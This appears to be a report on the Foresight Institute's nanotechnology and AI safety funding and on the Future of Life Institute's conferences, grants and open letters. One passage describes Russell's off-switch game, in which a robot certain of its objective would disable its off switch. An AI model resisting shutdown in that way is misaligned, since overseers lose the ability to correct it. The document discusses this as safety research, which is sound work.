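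## Nanotechnology and the Foresight Institute

The Foresight Institute is older than any of the funders described so far, and for most of its history it had almost no money to give away. It used conferences, small prizes and voluntary safety rules to try to influence the development of molecular manufacturing, a technology that still does not exist. Since 2023 it has also funded AI safety on a modest scale. Its yearly income grew from $0.5 million in 2020 to $9.4 million in 2024.

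### The founders' plan

Eric Drexler, Christine Peterson and James Bennett founded Foresight in California in 1986, the year Drexler published *Engines of Creation*. Many early members came from the L5 Society, which campaigned for human settlements in space. The historian Patrick McCray tells the story in *The Visioneers* (2012). He uses the word for people who combine a grand picture of the future with engineering studies and a gift for winning supporters. His main examples include Drexler and the physicist Gerard O'Neill, who designed space colonies and worked with Drexler when Drexler was a student.

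Drexler thought that somebody would eventually learn to build with atomic precision, because every step towards it (better chemistry, protein design and microscopes) was worth taking for its own sake. He thought a ban would leave the technology to whoever ignored the ban. He concluded that responsible developers should develop it first, and that scientists, officials and the public needed time to prepare. Foresight therefore had reason from the beginning both to promote the technology and to warn about it.

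In 1991 Foresight created two sister organisations with money from the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing supported technical research, and the Center for Constitutional Issues in Technology dealt with law and policy.

### Runaway machines and cheap weapons

A calculation in *Engines of Creation* made nanotechnology frightening. If a machine could copy itself in 1,000 seconds and each copy did the same, after ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be 2<sup>36</sup>, or about 69 billion, machines. Drexler calculated that they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if they never ran short of materials or energy. No real population grows like that for long, but a machine able to feed on plants and soil might do terrible damage before it ran out of them, a scenario known as "grey goo".

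Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, examined the scenario of machines consuming the biosphere in a paper that Foresight published on its website in 2000. Machines that take living matter apart give off heat, so the faster they spread, the easier they are to detect. Freitas estimated that machines spreading slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere. That would give defenders time to respond if they were watching for the right signs and had the means to do so. The estimate depends on assumptions about machines that nobody has built, but it turned a vague fear into a more specific question about how to monitor for such machines.

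Drexler later regretted the attention that grey goo received. In a 2004 paper, he and Chris Phoenix argued that a molecular factory would not need free-roaming, self-feeding machines. It could stay in one place and run on purified chemicals, and it could not run on materials found in nature. Someone would have to build a dangerous replicator on purpose, so they worried more about deliberate harm, above all the rapid production of weapons.

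### The Drexler–Smalley dispute

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule, became Drexler's most damaging critic. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, he made two objections to the "assembler", Drexler's proposed machine for placing molecules. The first was that its "fingers" would be too fat. A chemical reaction involves many atoms in a very small space, and the machine would need to control them all with fingers made of atoms, which wouldn't fit. The second was that the fingers would be too sticky, because the machine might not be able to release a bonded atom in the right place.

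Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. In his designs, a tool carries one reactive molecule on its tip and presses it against the right spot on the product, and the tool's geometry prevents unwanted reactions. He pointed out that the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, already builds complex molecules to specification without fingers.

The two men continued the argument in *Chemical & Engineering News* on 1 December 2003. Smalley began courteously, crediting *Engines of Creation* with starting his interest in nanotechnology. He then argued that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, so machines like them could never make steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler answered that his machines would use neither water nor enzymes, but would bring molecules together by mechanical force. Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together does not make them react as intended.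 He ended by accusing Drexler and the people around him of having "scared our children".

Smalley's objections work better as a warning that molecular manufacturing is difficult than as a proof that it is impossible. In 1999 Hyojune Lee and Wilson Ho at Cornell had used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which moves a very fine tip over a surface, to bond a carbon monoxide molecule to a single iron atom. So a machine can make at least some chosen bonds by position. But they made one bond on a cold metal surface in a vacuum, while a molecular factory would have to make billions of different bonds with hardly any errors. Drexler had calculations for such a factory but no working part of it. Two decades later, nobody has built one or shown that it cannot exist.

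### Federal money and the lean years

The timing of the dispute hurt Foresight. President Clinton had announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and in 2003 Congress was giving it a firmer legal basis. Scientists who hoped for funding from the initiative had good reason to avoid a subject associated with grey goo. Steven Block, a Stanford biophysicist, complained that Drexler and the futurists around Foresight drew too heavily on science fiction, and he urged nanoscience to escape the "giggle factor". The law that Congress passed provided for a one-time feasibility study of molecular self-assembly, while the research money went mostly to new materials and small devices. In October 2004 the journalist Ed Regis described Drexler in *Wired* as pushed to the edge of the field he had helped create.

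In May 2005 Foresight renamed itself the Foresight Nanotech Institute. Around that time, people were starting to use "nanotech" to describe consumer products such as stain-resistant trousers and improved sunscreen. The institute went back to its old name in June 2009.

The Foresight Institute had little money. It took in $136,880 in 2010, according to ProPublica's data. Open Philanthropy's investigation quoted an income of $814,135 for 2013, but that was exceptional. Foresight took in $182,511 in 2012 and $223,038 in 2014, and it spent only $209,328 in 2013. The subject was therefore even more neglected than the published figure suggested. In each of the three years after 2013, Foresight spent more than it received, losing about $292,000 in all.

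### The Feynman Prizes

Foresight's best-known tool is a prize named after the physicist Richard Feynman, whose 1959 talk *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* discussed arranging atoms one by one. Foresight first awarded it in 1993, and since 1997 has given one prize for theory and another for experiment each year. In an appeal to donors in late 2023, Foresight called the annual prize of $5,000 "rather small" and hoped to raise it to $20,000. The money hardly matters to a professor with a large laboratory, so the prize must be valuable mostly as an honour.

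The first winner, Charles Musgrave, had modelled a tool for removing a single hydrogen atom from a surface, the kind of operation an assembler would need. Later prizes often went to other work, such as Charles Lieber's nanowires and Nadrian Seeman's DNA structures. In *Socio/intellectual patterns in nanoscale research*, the sociologists Anne Marcovich and Terry Shinn (2010) studied the laureates of 1993 to 2007 to find patterns in nanoscale research generally. Their choice suggests that the prize list had come to resemble a list of the field's leading scientists. They later argued that nanoscale researchers mostly stay within disciplines such as chemistry and physics, and work with people from neighbouring disciplines on particular projects. If that is right, the prize recognised good work that was happening anyway in established departments, and did little to create a profession of assembler-builders.

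Foresight credits the prize with spotting talent early, citing Fraser Stoddart, who won it in 2007 and shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for molecular machines. But Stoddart was already among the most eminent chemists in the world in 2007. David Baker is a better example. He won in 2004, soon after his group had designed a protein with a shape unknown in nature, and he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design. Colin Milburn, a scholar of science and literature, says in his book *Nanovision* that the prize fetishises Feynman and borrows his prestige.

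The $250,000 Feynman Grand Prize is for a much more specific achievement, which is building both a robotic arm that fits inside a 100-nanometre cube and a device that adds two eight-digit binary numbers and fits inside a 50-nanometre cube. Together they would show that machines can place things precisely and compute at that scale. Nobody has claimed the prize. It is probably too small to make anyone try, since Richard Jones estimates that even enlarging the field would cost hundreds of times more. The prize has mainly served as a measurable definition of success for Foresight.

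### Safety guidelines and a roadmap

In February 1999 Foresight and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing held a workshop in Monterey, California, to draft safety guidelines for molecular nanotechnology. The central rule was that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers could ensure this by making replicators depend on a fuel or component that does not occur in nature. The guidelines also discouraged designs that could evolve and recommended that developers make replicating systems traceable. Foresight revised the guidelines several times, and by 2006 they included scorecards that researchers, companies and governments could use to rate themselves.

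Foresight's guidelines had a precedent in the rules that biologists adopted for recombinant DNA in the 1970s. The US National Institutes of Health could enforce those rules by withdrawing money from institutions that broke them, but Foresight had no comparable power over anyone. No one has yet come close enough to building a replicator to test the guidelines. If the technology arrives, they might still save time by giving regulators a draft to start from.

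The 2007 roadmap, *Productive Nanosystems*, addressed the complaint that Drexler had described a goal but no way to reach it. Foresight wrote it with Battelle, a large nonprofit that helps run several US national laboratories, and scientists from some of those laboratories took part. It proposed starting with DNA and proteins, which fold and assemble themselves in water. Researchers would use these soft structures as frames to hold other molecules in place, then move gradually to harder materials and more controlled conditions. This was also a sensible reply to Smalley, because the first stages used only the kind of chemistry he accepted. Jones doubted that anyone could make the later step from soft to hard materials.

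### The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology

Phoenix and Mike Treder founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in December 2002 to study what molecular manufacturing would do to the world. They had far less money than even Foresight and offered no prizes or large conferences. They published a list of thirty studies they thought were urgently needed, on subjects from technical feasibility to arms races, and convened a task force whose members wrote essays on the risks. Later they organised a set of scenarios of how the technology might arrive.

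Phoenix and Treder, who studied only the technology's consequences, argued that one carefully guarded international programme should develop it early, before several rivals could do so in a race, and then release factories with built-in limits on what they could make. They wrongly thought the technology was almost certain to exist by about 2025. Their case for hurrying depended heavily on that forecast, because a single early programme makes much less sense if nobody else is close to developing the technology.

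Unlike Foresight, the centre had no programme of technical prizes to protect, but its founders shared Drexler's confidence that the machines would work. Anyone who doubted this would be unlikely to have spent years studying the consequences. A risk analyst can therefore be independent of a technology's promoters and still share their mistakes. The centre later became largely inactive, which left Foresight as the main organisation still interested in the subject.

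### Workshops, fellows and Vision Weekends

*Accelerating Toward Futures of Existential Hope* (2018), Foresight Institute's letter to donors, described two-day technical workshops at which scientists from different fields formed teams and competed to write project proposals. Foresight wanted $50,000 to bring in a new group of teams, and it was looking for donors to fund prizes of $1,000 to $10,000. The letter acknowledged that a workshop could produce a proposal, but carrying it out depended on finding further money. By 2023 each workshop had about fifty participants, including entrepreneurs and funders, and the best proposals won a development grant so that the team could continue afterwards.

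The fellowship offers mentoring, introductions and travel to conferences, and fellows keep their existing jobs. Foresight had sixty fellows in 2023, having accepted 30% of applicants. The number of applicants doubled for 2024 and the acceptance rate fell to 9%, which implies about 400 applicants for some 36 places. This demand shows that young scientists want the contacts, but not that the fellowship improves their work, because people selected from so many applicants would probably have done well anyway.

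Vision Weekends are Foresight's yearly festivals, where its groups on different technologies meet and discuss good futures. Ticket buyers and sponsors cover most of the cost of Foresight's events, so donors' money can go to other things. Foresight took in $580,641 from events of all kinds in 2024 and spent $610,730 on them, excluding staff time, according to the Foresight Institute's *Audited Financial Statements 2024* (2026).

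### The move into AI

AI was part of Drexler's thinking from the start. *Engines of Creation* has a chapter on thinking machines, which Drexler expected to speed up the design of molecular machines. By 2018 Foresight was holding a yearly meeting on coordination in AI safety, attended by people from OpenAI, DeepMind, Google Brain and other organisations. Foresight needed only about $30,000 for it, and offered sponsors a place at the next meeting, which was otherwise by invitation.

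Foresight followed with grants in August 2023. It had a budget of $1 million and received more than eighty applications in three months. By then it had made three grants and thought fifteen applicants deserved early funding, more than it could afford. The programme then grew quickly, at least nominally.

| Date | Stated budget for grants | Usual size of a grant |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | $1m | not stated |
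| Late 2024 | $1.5m to $2m a year | not stated |
| May 2025 | $4.5m to $5.5m a year | $10,000 to over $300,000 |
| Mid-2026 | about $3m a year | $10,000 to $100,000 |

The 2024 range comes from the Foresight Institute's *New funding category open in Foresight's AI safety grants*, and the 2025 range from its *Guidelines and Policies* (2025). In a call for proposals with a June deadline, the institute spoke of continuing to give about $5 million a year, although it had announced less than half that figure the previous winter. Its audited accounts show that it spent $1.52 million on the AI safety programme in 2024, which fits the smaller range. It ended that year with $1.42 million reserved for AI safety, so it would have needed several million dollars in new gifts to give away $5 million in 2025. Even $5 million would have been under 1% of the $566 million that Manifund counts for 2025.

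Foresight, a small funder, has tried to make a difference by supporting work that large funders neglect. In 2025 it excluded general research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and favoured computer security, safe interaction among multiple AI systems and people, tools that automate research and forecasting, and neurotechnology. Reviewers at Foresight checked each proposal first, outside technical advisers looked at the stronger ones, and some applicants had a 15-minute interview. Decisions took 8 to 12 weeks.

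Neurotechnology is the oddest item on the list. Its supporters hope that people with better links between brain and computer could keep up with AI, or that a whole brain emulation, a detailed working copy of a brain in software, would think in ways that humans understand. Foresight also funds "lo-fi" emulations, which imitate a person's brain activity and behaviour without copying every cell. A funder who expects advanced AI within a few years should doubt that brain emulation will arrive in time to help. Foresight asks for meaningful progress within one to three years. The cheaper lo-fi emulations may achieve that, but it is much harder to see how a full emulation could.

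In 2025 and 2026 Foresight reorganised the programme around shared workspaces. Foresight Institute's *AI for safety and science nodes in Berlin and the Bay Area* announced two hubs to mark the institute's fortieth anniversary, one in Berlin and one in San Francisco, which offer grants, desks and computing power. Applicants who want only money succeed only in exceptional cases. This favours people who can move to one of two expensive cities, though Foresight argues that most of the value comes from working side by side.

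The latest call for proposals, Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, closed on 31 October 2026, with typical grants of $30,000 to $100,000. It had three parts:

- computing equipment that individuals or communities own and control themselves
- better ways for people and AI systems to cooperate, including insurance against harm from AI
- research in biology, neuroscience and nanotechnology that uses AI as its main tool

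Foresight expects to take about three months to review proposals. Applicants can let Foresight share their proposals with Lightcone Commons, which gives them a second chance at funding without a second application.

Foresight's approach stems from a worry that a few companies could end up controlling the computers, the talent and the decisions, which it thinks would be bad for both safety and innovation. Its remedy resembles Vitalik Buterin's defensive accelerationism. A serious objection is that advanced AI systems might help people make weapons, and a government can watch five large data centres much more easily than 50,000 private machines. Local computing is safest where the systems that run on it are too weak to do great harm, and Foresight cannot guarantee that they will stay that weak.

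### Longevity and existential hope

Foresight has worked on ageing for years, initially because molecular machines might repair cells. A 2018 workshop called *Atomic Precision for Healthspan* matched the main obstacles in ageing research with techniques from other sciences. In 2023 Foresight and three partners launched the Longevity Prize, whose first award went to new hypotheses about neglected approaches. The 2026 call covers bolder ideas, including biostasis, preserving a body in the hope of reviving it later. People who give at least $10,000 a year can join a group that discusses how to lengthen their own lives.

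Most of Foresight's longevity work has little to do with existential risk. Longer lives would be good for other reasons, and some people argue that those who expect to live for centuries will take more care of the future, but this is speculative. Money given to Foresight without conditions may well pay for longevity work, so a donor who cares only about catastrophe should restrict the gift, as many have.

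Foresight's "existential hope" programme takes its name from a term that Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord proposed in 2015 at the Future of Humanity Institute. They observed that a single event could greatly raise the expected value of the future as well as lower it. They called an event that raises it, such as the origin of life, an existential eucatastrophe, and used "existential hope" to mean the chance of another one.

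Foresight started the programme in 2018 with a website, for which it sought $20,000. The programme now includes a podcast, artworks and fellows, and it held its first dedicated day of meetings in February 2023. It also supports "tech trees", diagrams of what researchers in a field would have to solve and in what order. The rationale is that people who can describe only disasters may have trouble agreeing on what to build, and that a positive goal attracts talented people whom a warning would put off. Foresight reports that the podcast's audience grew by 30% in a year. This is evidence of interest, but finding out whether anyone chose a safer project because of it would take a different kind of study.

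### Income and donors

Foresight's accounts show a small charity that suddenly became several times larger.

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $0.14m | $0.13m | $0.32m |
| 2016 | $0.28m | $0.40m | $0.66m |
| 2020 | $0.50m | $0.40m | $0.98m |
| 2021 | $1.60m | $1.05m | $1.76m |
| 2022 | $2.40m | $1.97m | $1.92m |
| 2023 | $3.56m | $2.62m | $3.02m |
| 2024 | $9.36m | $3.75m | $8.89m |

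The growth began before the AI grants. Part of it may have been money intended for another organisation. In 2021 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $485,000 for the AI Objectives Institute, which was separate from Foresight but used it as its receiving charity. That sum equals 30% of Foresight's income for the year.

Much of the jump in 2024 came from $4.5 million in cryptocurrency gifts, which made up more than half of all contributions. Donors restricted nearly all of that money to AI safety and an endowment. At the end of the year, Foresight's largest restricted fund was a $2.03 million endowment for whole brain emulation. The fund for the Feynman Prizes held $421,984, enough to pay the Grand Prize if someone won it. Foresight says it generally converts most cryptocurrency gifts into dollars as soon as it reasonably can, and that the board must approve any exception. It still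 held coins that had cost $3.0 million, about a third of its assets, so a sharp fall in Bitcoin would hurt its finances.

The Foresight Institute's spending reflects its shift towards AI safety. In 2024 the AI safety programme accounted for 41% of the total, while awards of every kind, including the Feynman Prizes, accounted for less than 1% ($32,520).

Outsiders know about Foresight's donors mainly from the funders' own disclosures. The Future of Life Institute, best known for warning about AI, has been among the most generous and has paid for much of Foresight's work on optimism. The Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2023) lists a $1 million grant for existential hope in July 2023. The funder gave another $290,000 that October for the same programme and the tech trees, and $485,000 in July 2026 to expand existential hope to more countries and points of view (Future of Life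 Institute, *Foresight Institute*, 2026).

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended grants to Foresight of $80,000 in 2022, $51,000 in 2024 and $175,000 in 2025. In 2026 the total rose to $1,113,000, with $1,062,000 from Jaan Tallinn and $51,000 from Dustin Moskovitz. About $293,000 of Tallinn's share appears to be a matching pledge. The 2026 total is more than Foresight's income in any year from 2010 to 2020. In the 2024 round, the fund recommended $166,000 for the MSEP Project, which develops software for designing molecular systems, more than it recommended for Foresight. Tallinn has therefore put a little money directly into nanotechnology, which large funders have rarely done.

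Most of Foresight's donors remain unknown. Known grants from these two funders before 2025 account for at most about an eighth of the $13.3 million it received in contributions between 2022 and 2024. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, the general page on the hubs, lists three other backers alongside unnamed private ones: Protocol Labs, which develops decentralised data storage, and the investment firms Gigafund and 100 Plus Capital. 100 Plus Capital is the firm of Sonia Arrison, who sits on Foresight's board. Gifts from directors are normal at small charities, but readers of Foresight's arguments should know that a company that sells decentralised technology is paying for a programme that presents decentralisation as the safer path.

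### Can a promoter judge the dangers?

Foresight says it promotes technology selectively. It aims to "reward excellence, restrain recklessness" and to build a community that encourages good uses and makes accidents and misuse less likely. It also teaches its fellows about Bostrom's idea of differential technology development.

People who think a technology is impossible have no reason to study its dangers, so the first warnings will usually come from people who believe in it. The early history of nanotechnology supports this. Drexler publicised the danger of runaway replicators in the same book that made the technology famous, and the warning did his cause great harm. Foresight then published Freitas's study of how such machines could spread and wrote safety rules for a technology that did not exist. Hardly anyone else was interested enough to do this work.

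Believers in molecular manufacturing find it harder to judge whether to develop it at all. If Foresight concluded that it was too dangerous, the institute would have to give up its oldest prizes, its workshops and many of its supporters. Foresight may be right to favour development, but outsiders should give its conclusion less weight than the same conclusion from someone with nothing to lose by rejecting it.

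Its current rules are more concerning than its history. The general page on the hubs lists reducing existential risk from AI as the first criterion for grants, but exempts nanotechnology and longevity projects from the AI safety criteria. The other published criteria cover things like competence and fit with Foresight's interests, but not whether a nanotechnology project could itself do harm. Foresight would presumably refuse an obviously dangerous project, but its 2026 call invites proposals for automated nanotechnology, in which AI helps design and build molecular machines. This kind of work could shorten the warning time that Open Philanthropy's interviewees counted on.

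Most of Foresight's nanotechnology grants are below $100,000, and any one of them probably cannot speed up such a difficult technology by much. But Foresight asks donors to believe that small, early grants can open up neglected fields. If that is true for AI security, it is also true for molecular machines, and the dangers would then arrive sooner along with the benefits.

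## Artificial intelligence and the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) began in 2014 as a group of volunteers that included the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn. It focused on AI, which large companies were already building, and had to persuade their researchers that safety was a respectable subject. Foresight, by contrast, had spent decades trying to interest scientists in a technology that hardly anyone was building. In the first half of 2015, FLI held a meeting of about 80 people, published an open letter, secured a $10 million pledge and chose 37 research projects to fund.

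### The Puerto Rico conference

The conference "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges" took place in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. Its eleven-member scientific committee included the three founders of DeepMind, Peter Norvig of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Russell and Norvig wrote the standard textbook on AI. Working researchers could accept an invitation from this committee more easily than one from people known mainly for their warnings. Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Cambridge centre provided the money and organisation, according to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015).

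The guests disagreed about how serious the danger was. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky had warned for years that advanced AI might end humanity, while most academic AI researchers did not seem worried. FLI also invited economists and lawyers, whose subjects were relevant whether or not AI threatened humanity.

FLI admitted no journalists and did not publicise the conference until it was over, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It also applied a stricter version of the Chatham House Rule. The rule normally lets guests repeat what they hear if they do not reveal who said it, but FLI let nobody share another person's talk or remarks without permission. A company researcher could therefore admit to being worried, or call the worry nonsense, without being quoted in the news. But outsiders know only what the guests later signed, not how much they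 still disagreed.

The order of the programme probably helped too. Sessions usually had a few 20-minute talks followed by a panel discussion, and both full days included more than two hours for small groups and "free play" on the beach. The guests discussed jobs and when human-level AI might arrive before they reached the most divisive subject, the "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. That session came late on the second full day. Bostrom, Tallinn and Elon Musk were among the speakers, and Yudkowsky sat on the panel with DeepMind's Shane Legg.

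### A letter that both sides could sign

The conference was meant to identify useful research, so the guests did not have to agree on whether AI could cause human extinction. Soon afterwards FLI published an open letter and a longer document on research priorities. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, both reflected the discussions in San Juan. The letter called for work on making AI "robust and beneficial", so that AI systems do what people want them to do. People could readily sign it whether they were worried about extinction or about faulty self-driving cars. The signatories included the founders of DeepMind and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft.

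The priorities document became a journal article by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. FLI drew on it for a call for proposals, which listed four problems for computer scientists:

- verification: proving that a system has the formal properties its designers specified
- validity: making sure that a system which meets its specification does not behave badly anyway
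- security: stopping outsiders from manipulating the system
- control: keeping people in charge of the system once it is running

Computer scientists already worked on verification and security, so they could enter the new field without changing profession.

Musk announced his $10 million gift on 15 January, explaining that he had seen "all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important" and agreed with them. He had spoken at the conference, so the letter may have done less to change his mind than to show that serious researchers would accept his funding.

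The call for proposals was blunter than the letter. It warned that creating AI at or above the human level would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last. It gave priority to research that would still be useful if AI came to "greatly supersede current capabilities" (Future of Life Institute, *Grants RFP Overview*, 2015). The researchers who signed the letter had not endorsed those priorities, although their signatures helped raise the money for them.

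### The first competition

Applicants had until 1 March 2015 to send a rough budget and a summary of a few hundred words. About 300 applied, asking for around $100 million in total, as Tegmark (2015) reported in *AI grant results*. An expert panel chose roughly the best quarter, and those applicants had until 17 May to submit a full proposal of up to 15 pages, or 20 for a research centre. Outside experts reviewed the proposals confidentially, and a panel of scientists ranked them and adjusted their budgets. The reviewers considered scientific quality, the chance of success and the expected benefit per dollar.

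On 1 July the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced 37 winners and about $7 million in grants (Kumar, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, 2015). About one in eight applicants won a grant, as did about half of those who wrote full proposals. FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives a slightly lower total, $6.5 million. The money went through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, so legally FLI only recommended the grants.

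FLI could spend no more than $6 million of Musk's gift on this round, at $2 million a year for three years. Ten one-year projects costing $300,000 each, for example, would have needed $3 million in the first year, when only $2 million was available, and nothing after that. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 without this restriction, and its staff helped applicants spread their budgets over a longer period.

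Open Philanthropy also influenced which projects won grants. Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers and now the chief executive of Anthropic, joined the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals in the first round. Ten went through, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy's staff believed the ten would otherwise have failed at that stage.

Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) reports that its staff were pleased with the winners but found faults in the process. FLI had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some strong applicants from leading institutions then withdrew, possibly because so little money did not justify writing a long proposal. The staff thought this might partly explain why the winners included so little work on deep learning, the method behind almost all of today's leading AI systems.

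Most of the grants were small. A joint Oxford–Cambridge centre on AI policy was to get $1.5 million, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. That left an average of about $150,000 for each of the other 36 projects. Open Philanthropy was later surprised that many of the three-year projects cost about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect to pay for one graduate student.

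People who had been at the Puerto Rico conference led at least ten of the 37 projects, and some of them, including Russell and Francesca Rossi, had sat on its scientific committee. The field was so small that FLI could hardly have avoided this, but attendees had an obvious advantage because they had heard which problems the organisers cared about. Open Philanthropy disclosed ties of its own, including that two of its analysts shared a house with the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, which had submitted two proposals.

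### What the projects produced

Russell received $342,727 to study how a machine could learn what people want. His group described the problem as a game between a person and a robot. The robot's only aim is to satisfy the person's preferences, which it has to infer from her actions. The researchers called this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and published it at a leading AI conference in 2016.

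Russell's group then used the same idea to ask whether a robot would let someone switch it off. Suppose the robot estimates that its plan has a 70% chance of gaining the person 10 points and a 30% chance of losing her 10. Carrying out the plan without telling her first is worth 4 points on average (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10). If the robot announces the plan first, and she switches it off whenever the plan is bad, the average rises to 7 (0.7 × 10). The robot therefore has a reason not to disable the switch. A robot that was certain of its objective would gain nothing by waiting, and the group showed that it would disable the switch (Kumar, *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, 2016).

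The argument also holds only if the person judges well. If she misjudges 40% of plans, good and bad alike, waiting is worth only 3 points (0.7 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.4 × 10), and the robot would do better to ignore her.

Other projects held workshops. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, held one for 25 people in April 2016 on controlling autonomous systems and planned a second for that autumn. It invited some scientists who had never worked on the subject, hoping they would take it up. Jacob Steinhardt, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, used grant money for a workshop at the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning, where he could reach people who would not have travelled to a meeting about AI safety. AI Impacts, a small project that studies the future course of AI, received $49,310, enough for about a year of part-time research (Grace, *New funding for AI Impacts*, 2015).

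After 18 months FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. These counts measure the grantees' activity, but not how much they learned. Daniel Dewey tried to judge the value of the projects in Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). He thought four were particularly likely to help the field grow, and nine more looked promising and would probably not have happened without the competition. Eight others had gone to people in the effective altruism movement who might well have done similar work anyway. Dewey had helped to run the competition and acknowledged that he had not studied the projects in depth.

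Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about researchers who relabel their existing work as AI safety without changing it. The breadth of the 2015 letter made this easier, because almost any work on reliable software could count as "robust and beneficial" AI. Reviewers would have struggled to tell which researchers had become interested in safety and which had only relabeled their work.

The clearest success was the growth of Russell's own programme. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years, 16 times the size of his FLI grant, to launch a Center for Human-Compatible AI under his leadership. The centre may owe more to Russell's reputation than to FLI. A programme director at the US National Science Foundation also contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter, and Russell helped to get similar language into one of the foundation's calls for proposals,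 so the letter may have influenced public funding too.

### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 FLI held another invitation-only conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1975. This time FLI wanted the guests to agree on how people should develop and use AI.

The organisers started with a long list of opinions from published reports and merged those that overlapped. They then surveyed the guests before they arrived and used the answers to rewrite the list. At the conference, small groups criticised the draft and proposed new principles, sometimes leaving several rival versions of one principle. Finally, the organisers asked all the guests how strongly they supported each version. The final list had 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion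 in Asilomar* (2017).

Fewer than 90% of guests may have supported the whole list. If each principle had exactly 90% support, and support for one had nothing to do with support for another, only about 9% of guests would have supported all 23 (0.9<sup>23</sup>). The true share was probably much higher, because the same few people are likely to have objected to several principles.

Supporters of the same principle could interpret it differently. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, took the principle against strong assumptions about upper limits on future AI capabilities to mean that safety researchers should prepare for AI that is as capable as possible. Dan Weld, another signatory, agreed with the wording but disliked the apparent implication that superhuman AI was an urgent danger. He was much more worried about job losses and terrorists. Requiring 90% support favors wording that both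 men can accept, but such wording gives little guidance when they disagree about what to do next.

The principles could not bind anyone. Guests who worked for companies had no power to commit their employers, let alone their employers' competitors. The principle that "an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided" does not specify which governments should act, what they should stop doing, or how anyone would check. FLI could have required its grant recipients to follow the principles, but the largest AI developers did not need its grants.

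A public principle can be useful because an employee can quote it in an argument with a manager, a journalist can ask a signatory why his company is ignoring it, and a legislator can use it as a first draft. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles*, about 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 other people eventually signed the principles, which made it harder to claim that only outsiders worried about the long-term dangers of AI. But all of this depends on embarrassment, which puts little pressure on a company when a competitor is about to release a better product.

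### Later grant programmes

FLI had planned to spend the remaining $4 million of Musk's gift on the areas that proved most promising. In 2018 it awarded $2 million to ten projects on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do (Conn, 2018, *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*). This call was much narrower than the 2015 call. By then FLI could ask openly for research on very advanced AI, instead of approaching it through verification and security. The two competitions used at most about $8 million of the $10 million.

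Vitalik Buterin's gift made possible a $25 million programme in 2021, which widened the scope again. Aligning AI with human interests was only one example under one of its four headings. The other three headings covered avoiding damage to international cooperation (such as through nuclear war or an arms race in autonomous weapons), improving that cooperation, and developing hopeful goals that countries might share. FLI reasoned that humanity would flourish or fail together, so distrust between governments could be as dangerous as a badly designed machine. It later added programmes on nuclear war and, for doctoral students, on AI governance in the United States and China.

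The doctoral fellowships in AI safety were a much longer commitment than the grants of 2015. For applicants in November 2025, they covered five years of tuition and fees, a living stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada, and $10,000 for research costs, according to Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities. Each student would therefore cost at least $210,000 before tuition. FLI has paused the programme for new applicants in autumn 2026. A student who started then would finish in about 2031, a long wait if FLI is right about how fast AI is advancing. The pause also means that FLI avoids new five-year commitments while it is quickly spending Buterin's gift.

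Others now pay for much of the technical research that FLI once funded almost alone. The British government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which has £27 million from several governments, companies and charities and has announced its first 60 grants. Coefficient Giving's spending is many times larger, so an extra dollar from FLI for technical research probably does less good than it did in 2015.

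### From open letters to campaigns

FLI was campaigning long before it called for a pause in AI development, though the extent and targets of its demands later changed. The *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists the institute's open letters and grants as the main results of its first full year. One letter, from the summer of 2015, urged a global ban on offensive autonomous weapons. According to Open Philanthropy, FLI's plans for 2016 included a campaign on nuclear weapons and about $150,000 for a two-person communications team.

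| Year | Letter or statement | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Research priorities | More research on robust and beneficial AI |
| 2015 | Autonomous weapons | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons |
| 2017 | Asilomar principles | Responsible development of AI |
| 2023 | Pause letter | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| 2025 | Superintelligence | A ban until its conditions are met |

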